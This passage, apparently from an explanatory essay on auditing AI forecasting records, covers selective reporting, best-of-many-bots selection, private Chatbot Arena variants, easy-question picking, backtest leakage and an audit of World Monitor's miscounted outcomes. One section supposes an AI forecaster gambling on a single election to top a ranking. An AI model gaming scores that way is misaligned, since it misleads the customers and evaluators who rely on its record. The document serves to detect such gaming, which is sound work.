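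Both rows come from the outsider's own collection. Comparing the 28 missing forecasts with everything on the website instead could mislead, because the collection might contain more of the difficult questions than the website does.

The missing forecasts may also have been less confident than the listed ones. If the missing forecasts were all at 55% and the listed ones at 80%, a calibrated forecaster would have been wrong on about 13 of the 28 missing forecasts and 22 of the 110 listed ones. Those counts nearly match the table, even though no forecast was left out because of its outcome. The outsider should therefore compare forecasts with similar stated probabilities. Forecasts about the same event also need care, since a single surprising election could account for most of the 14 misses.

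### Audits in medicine, psychology and finance

Medical researchers can check published results against a trial's protocol, the plan for what will be measured, which an ethics committee reviews before the trial begins. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared protocols approved by the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in 1994 and 1995 with the published articles. Of the 102 published trials, 82 had defined a primary outcome, the result meant to matter most. In 51 of those 82 (62%), the researchers had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome, and none of the articles mentioned a change to the protocol. That percentage may be unusually high, since *Catalogue of bias*, a summary in a medical journal, cites a review of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials selectively reported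 the primary outcome.

Of the 51 trials, 16 had changes that favoured statistically significant primary outcomes, 14 had changes that favoured nonsignificant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. To look for bias across all outcomes, Chan and colleagues tabulated each trial's outcomes by whether they were significant and whether they were fully reported. Significant outcomes had 2.4 times the odds of full reporting for measures of benefit (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 4.7 times for measures of harm (1.8 to 12.0). An odds ratio of 2.4 would arise, for example, if articles fully reported 71% of the significant outcomes and 50% of the others.

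These estimates leave out many outcomes. The team couldn't establish whether the results were significant for 22% of the benefit outcomes, often because nobody had published them. An audit of forecasts should have less trouble, since anyone can look up who won an election even if the forecast is no longer online.

The team also asked the researchers whether they had left anything out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the protocols and articles showed that all 42 had. So a developer's assurance that its record is complete is a poor substitute for a second list.

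In psychology, researchers can publish their hypotheses in a preregistration before they collect data. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. It found omitted hypotheses in 52% of the studies it could assess and added ones in 57%. The team expected added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. They probably had too little data to test the omitted ones in the same way. So a record can be very incomplete without clear evidence that the gaps favour its author.

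The closest precedent for auditing a forecasting record is a study of companies' forecasts of their own earnings. Chuk, Matsumoto and Miller (2013), in *Assessing methods of identifying management forecasts*, tested a commercial database that many academic studies had relied on. They picked companies at random from four size groups in each of six years and searched the companies' press releases for forecasts until they had 600 cases of a company that had issued at least one forecast in a given year. The database had no forecasts at all for 41% of those cases, and it included only 51% of the 1,756 press releases containing forecasts that they found.

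The database was less likely to include companies that had recently made losses or that few analysts followed. Yet among forecasts issued separately from earnings results, it was more likely to include bad news than good news. The vendor's main customers were interested in large, widely followed companies, which may explain much of the pattern without any intent to make companies look better. The omissions still distorted research. After a US rule in 2000 restricted private disclosures to favoured investors, the share of companies issuing forecasts rose by 17.5 percentage points in the hand-collected data but by only 7.9 points in the database.

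Chuk and colleagues also checked their own list by searching press releases for 279 forecasts they had found in companies' regulatory filings, and 261 of them (94%) appeared. They then drew 2,400 forecasts from the database and found a press release for 91%. They found no source for about 4%, some of which may have been errors in the database. Twelve forecasts that seemed to be missing from a newswire turned up when the team searched the same newswire through a different service. An outsider auditing an AI forecaster could similarly mistake a gap in the archive for an omission by the developer.

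### How many hidden misses would erase the skill?

If no second list exists, a reader can still calculate how many hidden misses would make a forecaster no better than someone who always says 50%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many forecasts are missing, unlike the worst-case bounds for listed forecasts without outcomes.

Take the overconfident forecaster with 75 published forecasts at 80% and a Brier score of 0.16. Its squared errors add up to 75 × 0.16 = 12, and each hidden miss at 80% would add 0.64. With n hidden misses, the score is

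(12 + 0.64n)/(75 + n)

This reaches 0.249 with 17 hidden misses and 0.253 with 18, so 18 are enough to erase the apparent skill. That forecaster had hidden 25.

The answer depends on how confident the hidden forecasts were. For N published forecasts with a mean score of B, and hidden misses that each gave the favoured side a probability p, the number needed is

n = N(0.25 − B)/(p² − 0.25), rounded up.

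For the same record, it would take 62 hidden misses at 60%, but only 11 at 95%.

The answer also depends on whether the hidden forecasts were all misses. If half were hits, hidden forecasts at 80% would score an average of 0.34, and it would take 75 of them, as many as the company published, to raise the overall score to 0.25. A reader might reasonably doubt that a company had hidden that many, and so trust a record that 18 hidden misses would have discredited.

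Scientists have argued over a very similar assumption. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed a fail-safe number for reviews that combine many published studies. Each study has a z, which measures how far its result is from what chance alone would produce on average. Adding the z's of all the studies and dividing by the square root of their number gives a combined z. Rosenthal asked how many unpublished studies with an average z of zero would bring the combined figure down to 1.645, the usual threshold for significance. If K published studies have an average of z̄, the fail-safe number X satisfies

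K z̄/√(K + X) = 1.645, so X = K² z̄²/2.706 − K.

A large fail-safe number is supposed to reassure readers, because it seems unlikely that researchers have so many unpublished studies in their file drawers.

Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, objected that the unpublished studies can't average zero if researchers withheld them because of their results. He imagined 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, of which only the 50 with a z above 1.645 are published. Those 50 average 2.06, and together they look like overwhelming evidence. The other 950 average −0.11, which is enough to cancel the published results. By Rosenthal's formula, it would take about 78 unpublished studies for each published one to make the result nonsignificant, but there are only 19. A reviewer who considered 78 implausible would wrongly conclude that the effect was real.

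Scargle also gives a simpler example in which every published study has one unpublished counterpart with an equal and opposite z. The combined result is then exactly zero, however impressive the published studies look.

The same objection applies to forecasts. A reader who suspects that a developer hid its failures should assume that all the hidden forecasts were misses, and use 18 instead of 75.

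An outsider can use a sample to put an upper limit on how many misses a record could be hiding. In the 75-forecast record, 18 hidden misses would erase the skill. Suppose the record instead has 750 forecasts at 80%, with the same Brier score of 0.16. It would then take 174 hidden misses to bring the score to 0.25. If the outsider knows of 60 forecasts from independent sources and finds all of them in the record, at most about 5% of all forecasts, or about 39, are missing. If all 39 were misses at 80%, the score would worsen to 0.184. If they were all misses at 95%, it would worsen to 0.197.

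## Can a complete record still mislead?

A company can publish every forecast its bot made, with an outcome for each one, and still lead customers to overestimate the bot's skill. The bot may be the luckiest of many, it may have answered mostly easy questions, or its forecasts may all have depended on one event. The company may have generated the forecasts after the outcomes were known. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events.

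### The luckiest of 1,024 bots

Suppose a company runs 1,024 bots, and each flips a coin to answer the same ten toss-up questions. Each bot has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. If the company advertises that bot, the published record is complete because it includes all ten forecasts the bot made. Checking web archives and serial numbers won't reveal any gaps.

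To correct for this, a customer needs the number of bots. Let p be the probability that one unskilled bot would do at least this well, and M the number of bots the company ran. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one of them does this well is

1 − (1 − p)^M

When M × p is small, this is close to M × p, so multiplying p by the number of bots gives a quick correction.

| Bots run | Chance that at least one gets ten out of ten by luck | Straight hits needed before luck is less than 5% likely |
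|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8 |
| 100 | 9.3% | 11 |
| 1,024 | 63% | 15 |

A similar correction works for e-values. If the customer picks the best of 20 bots, they have to divide the imaginary winnings by 20, so a total of £30 becomes £1.50.

The best version's average score also needs correcting for luck. If equally good versions have scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will beat their true average by about 1.5 standard deviations, the best of 20 by 1.9 and the best of 100 by 2.5. For example, calibrated versions that each make 200 independent forecasts at 70% have an expected Brier score of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.013, so the best of 20 would score about 0.186 by luck alone.

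That figure is for versions that each answered different questions. When versions of one system answer the same questions, they tend to do well or badly on the same ones, so their scores differ less by chance. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the advantage of picking the best version halves, and the best of 20 would score about 0.198.

A customer who sees only the advertised bot doesn't know how many versions the company ran unless it declared them all in advance. Public contests show the number of entries, but the top score on a test with as many entries as ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, will still be partly due to luck.

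A customer who can't find out M can instead score the bot using only questions asked after the company chose it. On those questions, the coin-flipping champion would average five out of ten. Combining old and new results is less effective. If the best of the 20 independent versions makes another 200 forecasts, its score over all 400 will still average about 0.198, because the first 200, on which it was lucky, still count.

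### Funds that close and funds that gamble

Finance researchers study a similar effect called survivorship bias. For example, a list of the investment funds open today leaves out those that did badly and closed. Paleka and colleagues also see this bias in tests of AI forecasters.

Suppose 1,000 fund managers have no skill. Half are cautious, and each year they beat or trail the market by one percentage point with equal probability. The other half are bold and beat or trail it by ten. Any fund that trails by ten points closes, and the database drops it. After two years, 125 of the 500 bold funds remain, and each has beaten the market by ten points twice. An investor who looks up the first year's leaders will find that they all led again in the second year. In the third year these funds will on average match the market, even though their record looks like strong evidence of skill.

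The illusion disappears if the database keeps the closed funds. It then shows that of the 250 bold funds that led in the first year, half trailed by ten points in the second. An AI company that retires any version after one bad quarter should likewise keep those versions in its record.

A manager can also imitate skill with a single fund. Suppose he invests in the whole market and sells insurance, backed by the whole fund, against a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year. At a fair price, he gains about 5.3% a year on top of the market's return until the disaster happens and he loses everything. He has a 77% chance of avoiding the disaster for five years and beating the market in each of them, even though selling the insurance earns nothing on average. The returns alone don't distinguish him from a skilled manager, so an investor has to look at what the fund holds.

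A forecaster can also mislead with a complete record by giving a 1% chance to events that really have a 5% chance. After ten such forecasts on unrelated events, there is a 60% chance that none of the events has happened. If none has, the record will match that of someone who knew the events were almost impossible. The chance that none has happened doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th forecast.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

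A well-documented dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard that published a score only for the one they released. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes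 on the same leaderboard.

The team couldn't see the private scores, so it ran an experiment in which it submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models fell between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the advantage of choosing the best of many variants, but the paper's figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

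LMArena disputed these estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the width of the bell curve from which their simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, the best of 50 identical copies gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. LMArena added that even this advantage fades as new visitors vote, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

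LMArena is right about the identical copies. Their scores had margins of error of roughly ±20 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But with the same margins, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by luck before more votes came in.

The two sides also disagree about versions that really differ in quality. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a leaderboard's job. A version that is really better will stay ahead as new votes arrive, so its score doesn't exaggerate its quality. But Willison, a software developer, complained on his blog that LMArena's first reply had ignored the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well a company's models usually do. There are many such scores, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted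 more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. The site, now called Arena, has done neither. Its policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several variants and see the results in private. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This reduces the effect of luck in the private tests, but the other variants' scores remain unpublished.

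### Easy questions

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were as well as how good the forecaster was. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states it exactly, the expected score is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a toss-up but 0.0099 for an event with a 99% chance. A company can therefore improve its bot's average by choosing easy questions, even if it announces them all beforehand and publishes every result.

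Suppose bot A answers 900 questions that everyone knows are 99% certain and 100 toss-ups, which it puts at 50%. Bot B answers only the 100 toss-ups, but it has found information that lets it correctly give one side of each an 80% chance. The crowd forecast, which is the typical forecast of other people on the same questions, is 99% on the easy ones and 50% on the toss-ups.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
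| Expected Brier score | 0.034 | 0.160 |
| Crowd's score on the same questions | 0.034 | 0.250 |
| Improvement on the crowd | 0 | 0.090 |

Bot B's score is almost five times worse than bot A's, but only bot B's forecasts contain information that the crowd's don't. Comparing each bot with the crowd on the same questions shows this, whereas comparing both with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, would make bot A look very skilled.

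The 2020 essay *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* warns that forecasters can gain by picking easy questions. It says someone with a Brier score of b² should avoid questions with a probability between b and 1 − b, which is 40% to 60% for a score of 0.16. The range to avoid is wider, because a new question with probability p is expected to worsen the average whenever p(1 − p) is above the current score. At 0.16, the forecaster should skip everything between 20% and 80%, even if it knows the exact probabilities.

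The essay suggests making forecasters answer every question, or scoring them as if they had given the crowd's median forecast on any question they skipped. Under the second rule, skipping a question doesn't change a forecaster's score relative to the crowd's.

The crowd's forecast has to be from the same time as the bot's. If a bot answers on Friday and the company compares its answer with the crowd's forecast from Monday, the bot gets credit for reading the week's news. A bot could also copy the crowd. Paleka and colleagues point out that people on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A system that found those bets through a web search could match human accuracy without any judgement of its own. The researchers recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd,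 so that copying gets no credit.

Even when forecasters answer identical questions, their average Brier scores mostly reflect how they did on the uncertain ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but gives every toss-up 50% scores 0.125. Another gives every rare event 5% but lowers the average score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall score of about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so a customer who mainly wants warnings of rare disasters would choose the wrong forecaster by comparing averages. The record should therefore also give separate scores for likely, uncertain and unlikely events.

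### Everything on one election

A forecaster can also improve its chance of topping a ranking by being overconfident about one important event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that, in September 2024, has to answer many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. The system could gamble by assuming that one candidate will win and answering every question accordingly, whereas an honest forecaster would work out each probability under both results and average them.

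Their appendix simplifies this to a coin game. A hidden fair coin, which represents the election, determines whether all the later coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so an honest forecaster gives each later coin a 50% chance of heads. A gambler who bets that the hidden coin made heads more likely says 67% every time. Paleka and colleagues use a different scoring rule, but the expected Brier scores for this game are easy to work out.

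| | Honest forecaster | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden coin favours heads | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| Hidden coin favours tails | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Average of the two | 0.250 | 0.278 |

The gambler is worse on average but has almost an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. If the gamble succeeds, the gambler will also look well calibrated, because the events it gave a 67% chance happened about 67% of the time. Events the honest forecaster gave a 50% chance also happened about 67% of the time, so it will look badly calibrated. A company that runs one gambler for each candidate is nearly certain to have an excellent record to show.

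People do use such strategies. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI systems do this, because the systems' forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent with each other.

Adding questions doesn't always make it harder to win by luck with extreme forecasts. In a comment on *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, someone from Metaculus suggested that more than 20 questions would probably be enough to make such a win very unlikely. That may be true if each extreme forecast is a separate gamble. But if all the questions depend on the same election, adding more makes a forecaster who guessed the winner more likely to come out ahead.

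Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a forecaster over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that any one election can affect only one period. In the coin game, a gambler tested over three long periods has to guess all three hidden coins to beat the honest forecaster, which happens one time in eight. Over ten periods, the gambler needs at least eight correct guesses, which happens about 5% of the time.

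A customer with only one period of data can set aside the questions that depended on the election and see whether the bot still does well on the rest. The customer can also check the bot's forecast for the election itself. If the bot gave the winner a 52% chance but forecast the dependent questions as if that win were certain, its forecasts were inconsistent.

### Backtests presented as forecasts

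In a backtest, the system is supposed to use only information from before each question opened, so developers often let it search the web with a filter meant to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those filters work.

Researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They collected about 100 pages per question using Google's date filter, then repeated the search on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model graded each page from 0, for no relevant later information, to 4, for a page that directly revealed the answer. A grade of 3 or more counted as major leakage.

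| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |
| Pages that contained any later information | 33% | 35% |

Some of the pages had changed since they first appeared. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the dates shown on the pages would not have caught it.

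A page can even reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

To measure how much the leaks helped, the team gave a language model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as the 0.244 it got with no pages. With pages graded 3 or 4, its score improved to 0.108.

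Those two scores exaggerate the effect on an ordinary backtest. The team picked the 93 questions because Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer to each, and it gave the model those pages without the many that didn't reveal the answer. As a rough estimate, if the 41% of questions with a revealing page improved by the full 0.134 and the others didn't improve at all, the overall score would fall from 0.242 to about 0.187. That drop of about 0.055 is still about nine times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini in FutureSearch's test.

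The percentages in the table are also approximate, because they depend on the grading model. Its grades matched human reviewers' grades on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The same model also made the forecasts, so it might misread a page the same way in both roles.

Search engines rank even old pages using later knowledge, so removing pages that leak later information wouldn't solve the whole problem. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

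Questions written from news reports after the event can contain clues to their answers. One such set included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would think of asking that beforehand, so the answer is obviously yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Survivorship bias also affects which questions get written. If a company shuts down early in the year, reporters stop writing about it, so the test will include few questions about its later revenue.

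These leaks cannot affect a forecast that was public before the outcome was known. A customer should ask when each forecast became public and ignore any score that mixes backtests with live forecasts. If the company has only backtests, El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of web pages from before each question opened, although they did not test how well this works. A customer can also compare a system's backtest score with its live score. If the system scores 0.11 on backtests but 0.20 on many live questions of similar difficulty, leakage is a likely explanation.

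Backtests also make it easy to run many bots. A developer can try a hundred prompts on the same old questions and keep the best, so the correction for the number of bots applies even if no information leaked.

### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 Foster and Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals had rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true".

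To be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, a forecaster has to choose its probabilities partly at random. If it followed a fixed rule, rain could in principle fall on exactly the days when the rule gave less than a 50% chance of rain, and the forecasts would not match how often it rained. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with showing that no fixed rule is calibrated for every sequence. It adds that very little randomness is needed, since randomly rounding a fixed rule's output to a nearby number can be enough.

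Hart gives a short proof, which in outline goes as follows.

1. Treat forecasting as a game. Each day a "rainmaker" chooses rain or no rain, while the forecaster chooses a probability from 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Both can roll dice to decide, and both remember every earlier day. The forecaster's penalty is its calibration error, the average gap between its forecasts and how often it rained on the days it made them.
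2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan. It could work out each day's true chance of rain and state the nearest number on its list. Rounding would cause an error of at most five percentage points, and after enough days chance would add at most another five on average.
3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan the rainmaker might follow.
4. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a finite game who has a good reply to every plan also has a single plan, usually involving dice, that works equally well against all of them.
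5. The forecaster can follow that single plan without knowing anything about the rainmaker, or the weather.

Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an error of at most ten percentage points and 8,000 days for five, so the guarantee is weak for a record of a few hundred forecasts.

The forecaster must also learn each outcome before making its next forecast, so that it can correct past errors. A bot that predicts every morning whether a share price will rise could do this, but one that makes all its forecasts at once could not.

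Calibration obtained this way can be as useless as forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

### Tests that ignorance can't pass

A stricter test of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Sandroni showed in 2003 that for tests a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can also find a strategy that is likely to pass, whatever happens. Shmaya extended this to essentially every test that uses only the forecasts a single expert made and the outcomes.

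These results apply to tests that must accept a true expert on any subject, however unpredictable. Such a test can't require a low Brier score, because even a perfect expert forecasting fair coin flips would score 0.25. A customer can instead require a bot to beat the crowd on the same questions. That requirement would reject true experts on subjects where nobody can beat the crowd, but a customer has no reason to pay for those forecasts.

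Researchers have also found tests that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass, but these require more than an ordinary record. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the forecaster to provide a complete theory in advance, with probabilities for every possible course of events. The tester can then examine what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. No person could write down such a theory for world politics, but an AI developer could in principle provide a frozen copy of its system, which the tester could run on imaginary histories.

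*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* instead restricts how outcomes can arise, by assuming that their order carries no information, as with repeated draws from an urn of unknown contents. Under that assumption, a test that uses only the forecasts actually made can still reject an ignorant forecaster. Political events don't fit the assumption well, because one event often changes the chance of the next.

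Another approach is to make the forecaster risk money. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. The aim is to set terms that only a forecaster who can gather information will accept.

A customer's most practical option is to compare forecasters with each other. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that a true expert is guaranteed to pass, whatever strategies its rivals use. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant rival has a chance of passing only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. The test checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, a customer could pick 100 unrelated questions on which one bot forecast 70% and another forecast 30%. If 68 of those events happen, the bot that forecast 70% is well calibrated on them and the other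 is badly wrong, even if both look calibrated over their whole records.

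## What do checks of real AI forecasting records show?

The audit that led World Monitor to withdraw its scores in October 2026 found duplicated forecasts and substituted probabilities. It also found that the company's software had recorded outcomes without reading the data that decided them. Most of the tests for missing failures rely on the recorded outcomes being correct, so they would not have detected this problem.

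### World Monitor's July scorecard

World Monitor's forecasts come from fixed rules that turn signals, such as the number of recent conflict events in a region, into a probability. According to World Monitor's documentation, the rules sometimes blend in a prediction market price. A language model writes the explanation but doesn't set the probability.

Habib published the results in July. Of 124 closed forecasts, 92 were void and the other 32 had an average Brier score of 0.202. For each probability band, he also gave the number of forecasts, the average forecast and the percentage that happened. Readers can work out the counts below from these figures.

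| Stated probability of "yes" | Forecasts | "Yes" expected | "Yes" recorded | Hits expected | Hits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 10–20% | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 30–40% | 4 | 1.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 40–50% | 9 | 3.9 | 2 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 50–60% | 8 | 4.3 | 1 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 60–70% | 5 | 3.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 13.1 | 5 | 20.7 | 18 |

Habib concluded that the system was overconfident when it gave probabilities between 40% and 70%, and that it only modestly beat the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. That comparison was generous to the system, because only five of the 32 events happened and always saying 30% would have scored 0.15. On the three questions that also had an active prediction market, the market scored 0.010 and World Monitor scored 0.040, though Habib rightly called three questions an anecdote.

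### What a reader could have worked out in July

If the probabilities were right and the forecasts independent, the number of yeses would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. Five yeses against an expected 13.1 gives a z-score of −3.1. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 500 tries. Even if every forecast had been in the record twice, the z-score would only shrink to −2.2, which is still poor.

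The excess-success test finds no surplus of hits. The record has 18 against an expected 20.7, so z is −1.0.

Among forecasts below 50%, three of 19 events happened, against an expected 5.7. Among those above 50%, two of 13 happened, against an expected 7.4. Dropping misses from the record would have lowered the first frequency and raised the second. Both are too low, which suggests that the forecaster expects too many things to happen or that too many outcomes were wrongly marked "no". In July, Habib chose the first explanation, as nearly everyone would have.

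The obvious warning was the void rate of 74% (92 of 124 forecasts), about nine times Metaculus' historical rate. Infrastructure forecasts accounted for 76 of the voids, but the rate among the other forecasts was still 43%. Habib didn't give the probabilities of the void forecasts, so a reader calculating worst-case bounds had to allow for anything from a perfect score to a confident miss on each one. The Brier score for all 124 could therefore have been between 0.05 and 0.79.

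Publishing those probabilities would have helped a lot. If all 92 void forecasts had been at 54%, for example, the bounds would have narrowed to 0.21 and 0.27. The record would still have looked mediocre, but a reader would have known that counting the voids couldn't make the score terrible.

### What the audit found

World Monitor resolves many of its forecasts with software that reads a data feed after the deadline. For cyber threats and internet outages, the software misread the feeds' format, found no records and treated the result as zero. It then scored every forecast about cyber threat counts or outages as if nothing had happened, an error that World Monitor's documentation acknowledges.

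This casts doubt on most of the July table, because cyber and infrastructure each supplied 11 of the 32 scored forecasts. Habib had named cyber as the system's strongest subject, with a Brier score of 0.111, and infrastructure as its weakest, with 0.286. Both scores could have come from the same fault. If every outcome in both subjects was "no", the forecasts were typically around 33% for cyber and 53% for infrastructure. Cyber may therefore have scored better only because its forecasts had lower probabilities.

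World Monitor hasn't said how many of the 32 July outcomes were recorded wrongly. If eight of the 27 noes should have been yeses, that would explain the entire shortfall in yeses, and the overconfidence Habib had promised to fix might not have existed. But the forecasts could also have been overconfident despite the recording errors.

Correcting the software didn't make the cyber questions answerable. The feed keeps each relevant entry for less than a day, so the answer to a question about how many threats had appeared in a week depended on when the software checked the feed. For one forecast, it found 112 threats an hour after the deadline and none 18 hours after the deadline.

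World Monitor used language models to judge the outcomes of other questions from saved news articles. The software chose those articles by matching words in the question's template, which many questions could share, and it included articles published after the deadline. The audit checked all 27 yes-or-no verdicts reached this way. The cited articles didn't support 14 of them, and one more was probably wrong. The other 12 may have been right, but World Monitor voided all 27. It couldn't judge the questions again because its archive keeps articles for only about two weeks.

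The double counting came from software that reread old forecasts every day and reopened questions it had already resolved. While a question was open, the software also replaced its earlier probability with the latest one. Cyber questions included the current number of threats in their wording, so each new count looked like a new question.

Some voids were also explained incorrectly. In July, Habib attributed the voids to criteria that proved too vague. The audit found forecasts marked as having no available data when the feed did have data but World Monitor's software couldn't read it. An outsider who accepted the published reasons would have blamed the questions for what was partly a software fault.

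A few questions had only one possible outcome. World Monitor counted a shipping route as disrupted if its threat score was 50 or more, but it gave the Strait of Hormuz and the Kerch Strait a fixed starting score of 70 because they are in war zones. Forecasts of disruption there were certain to come true. The same was true of forecasts that GPS jamming would persist in the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Persian Gulf and the eastern Mediterranean, where it never fell near the threshold in 120 days of data.

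An outsider with the individual questions could have found much of this by looking up outcomes, but the July article gave only totals. If eight of the 27 noes were wrong, checking ten of them at random would have given a 99% chance of finding at least one error. At the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch's expert needed, this would have taken a little over two hours.

### The record after the audit

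World Monitor kept the original outcomes and probabilities alongside the corrections, so someone with access to its database can see what changed. The company has withdrawn its public scores until it has at least 30 distinct forecasts with outcomes, including at least five that came true and five that didn't. As of early December, it had not published a corrected score.

That minimum protects against small samples, but it wouldn't have caught the original problem. The July record had 32 scored forecasts, five yeses and 27 noes, so it would have just met the minimum if all 32 were distinct.

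By 8 October the company had voided 356 (95%) of the 375 closed forecasts it had shown to users, leaving 19 with outcomes. Its overall void rate was lower, at 71%, because the total also included 126 experimental bets that users never saw, none of which were void. World Monitor's page for programmers, *GetForecastScorecard*, describes a separate headline score that excludes both these experiments and artificially generated entries. A reader therefore has to check which forecasts each figure covers.

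World Monitor now wants fewer than 15% of its new forecasts to end up void. It has stopped publishing cyber forecasts and forecasts copied from prediction markets because it has no sound way to resolve them. Older forecasts of these two kinds remain in the totals as voids. However, the scorecard omits earlier forecasts about sovereign risk, interest rates and inflation, and currency stress from every figure, including the void rate. The company discloses this and explains that no data feed could check them. A complete record would still include those forecasts and count them as void.

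### ForecastBench, a record kept by someone else

Developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their systems' accuracy, as *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) noted when it introduced ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the benchmark's questions, collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, and calculates the scores, so developers can't remove misses or throw out questions they consider unfair.

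Each round has 250 "market" questions and 250 "dataset" questions, to use the terms of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results. Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Software generates the dataset questions from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

The most detailed outside check of the market results is a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. It also reports that an entry must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the institute fills in any missing forecast as 50%.

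Filling gaps with 50% removes most of the reason to skip hard questions, because a forecaster who knows the true probabilities never expects a score worse than the 0.25 given for a blank. If an entry averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips the 25 allowed in a round of 500, its score worsens to about 0.108. Filling gaps on market questions with the market's price would encourage skipping, because most entries do worse than the market.

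New entries also wait 50 days before they join the leaderboard, which gives questions time to resolve. By then rankings on market questions are mostly stable, although only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there. Many questions take far longer than 50 days to resolve. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 had resolved and counted towards the comparison.

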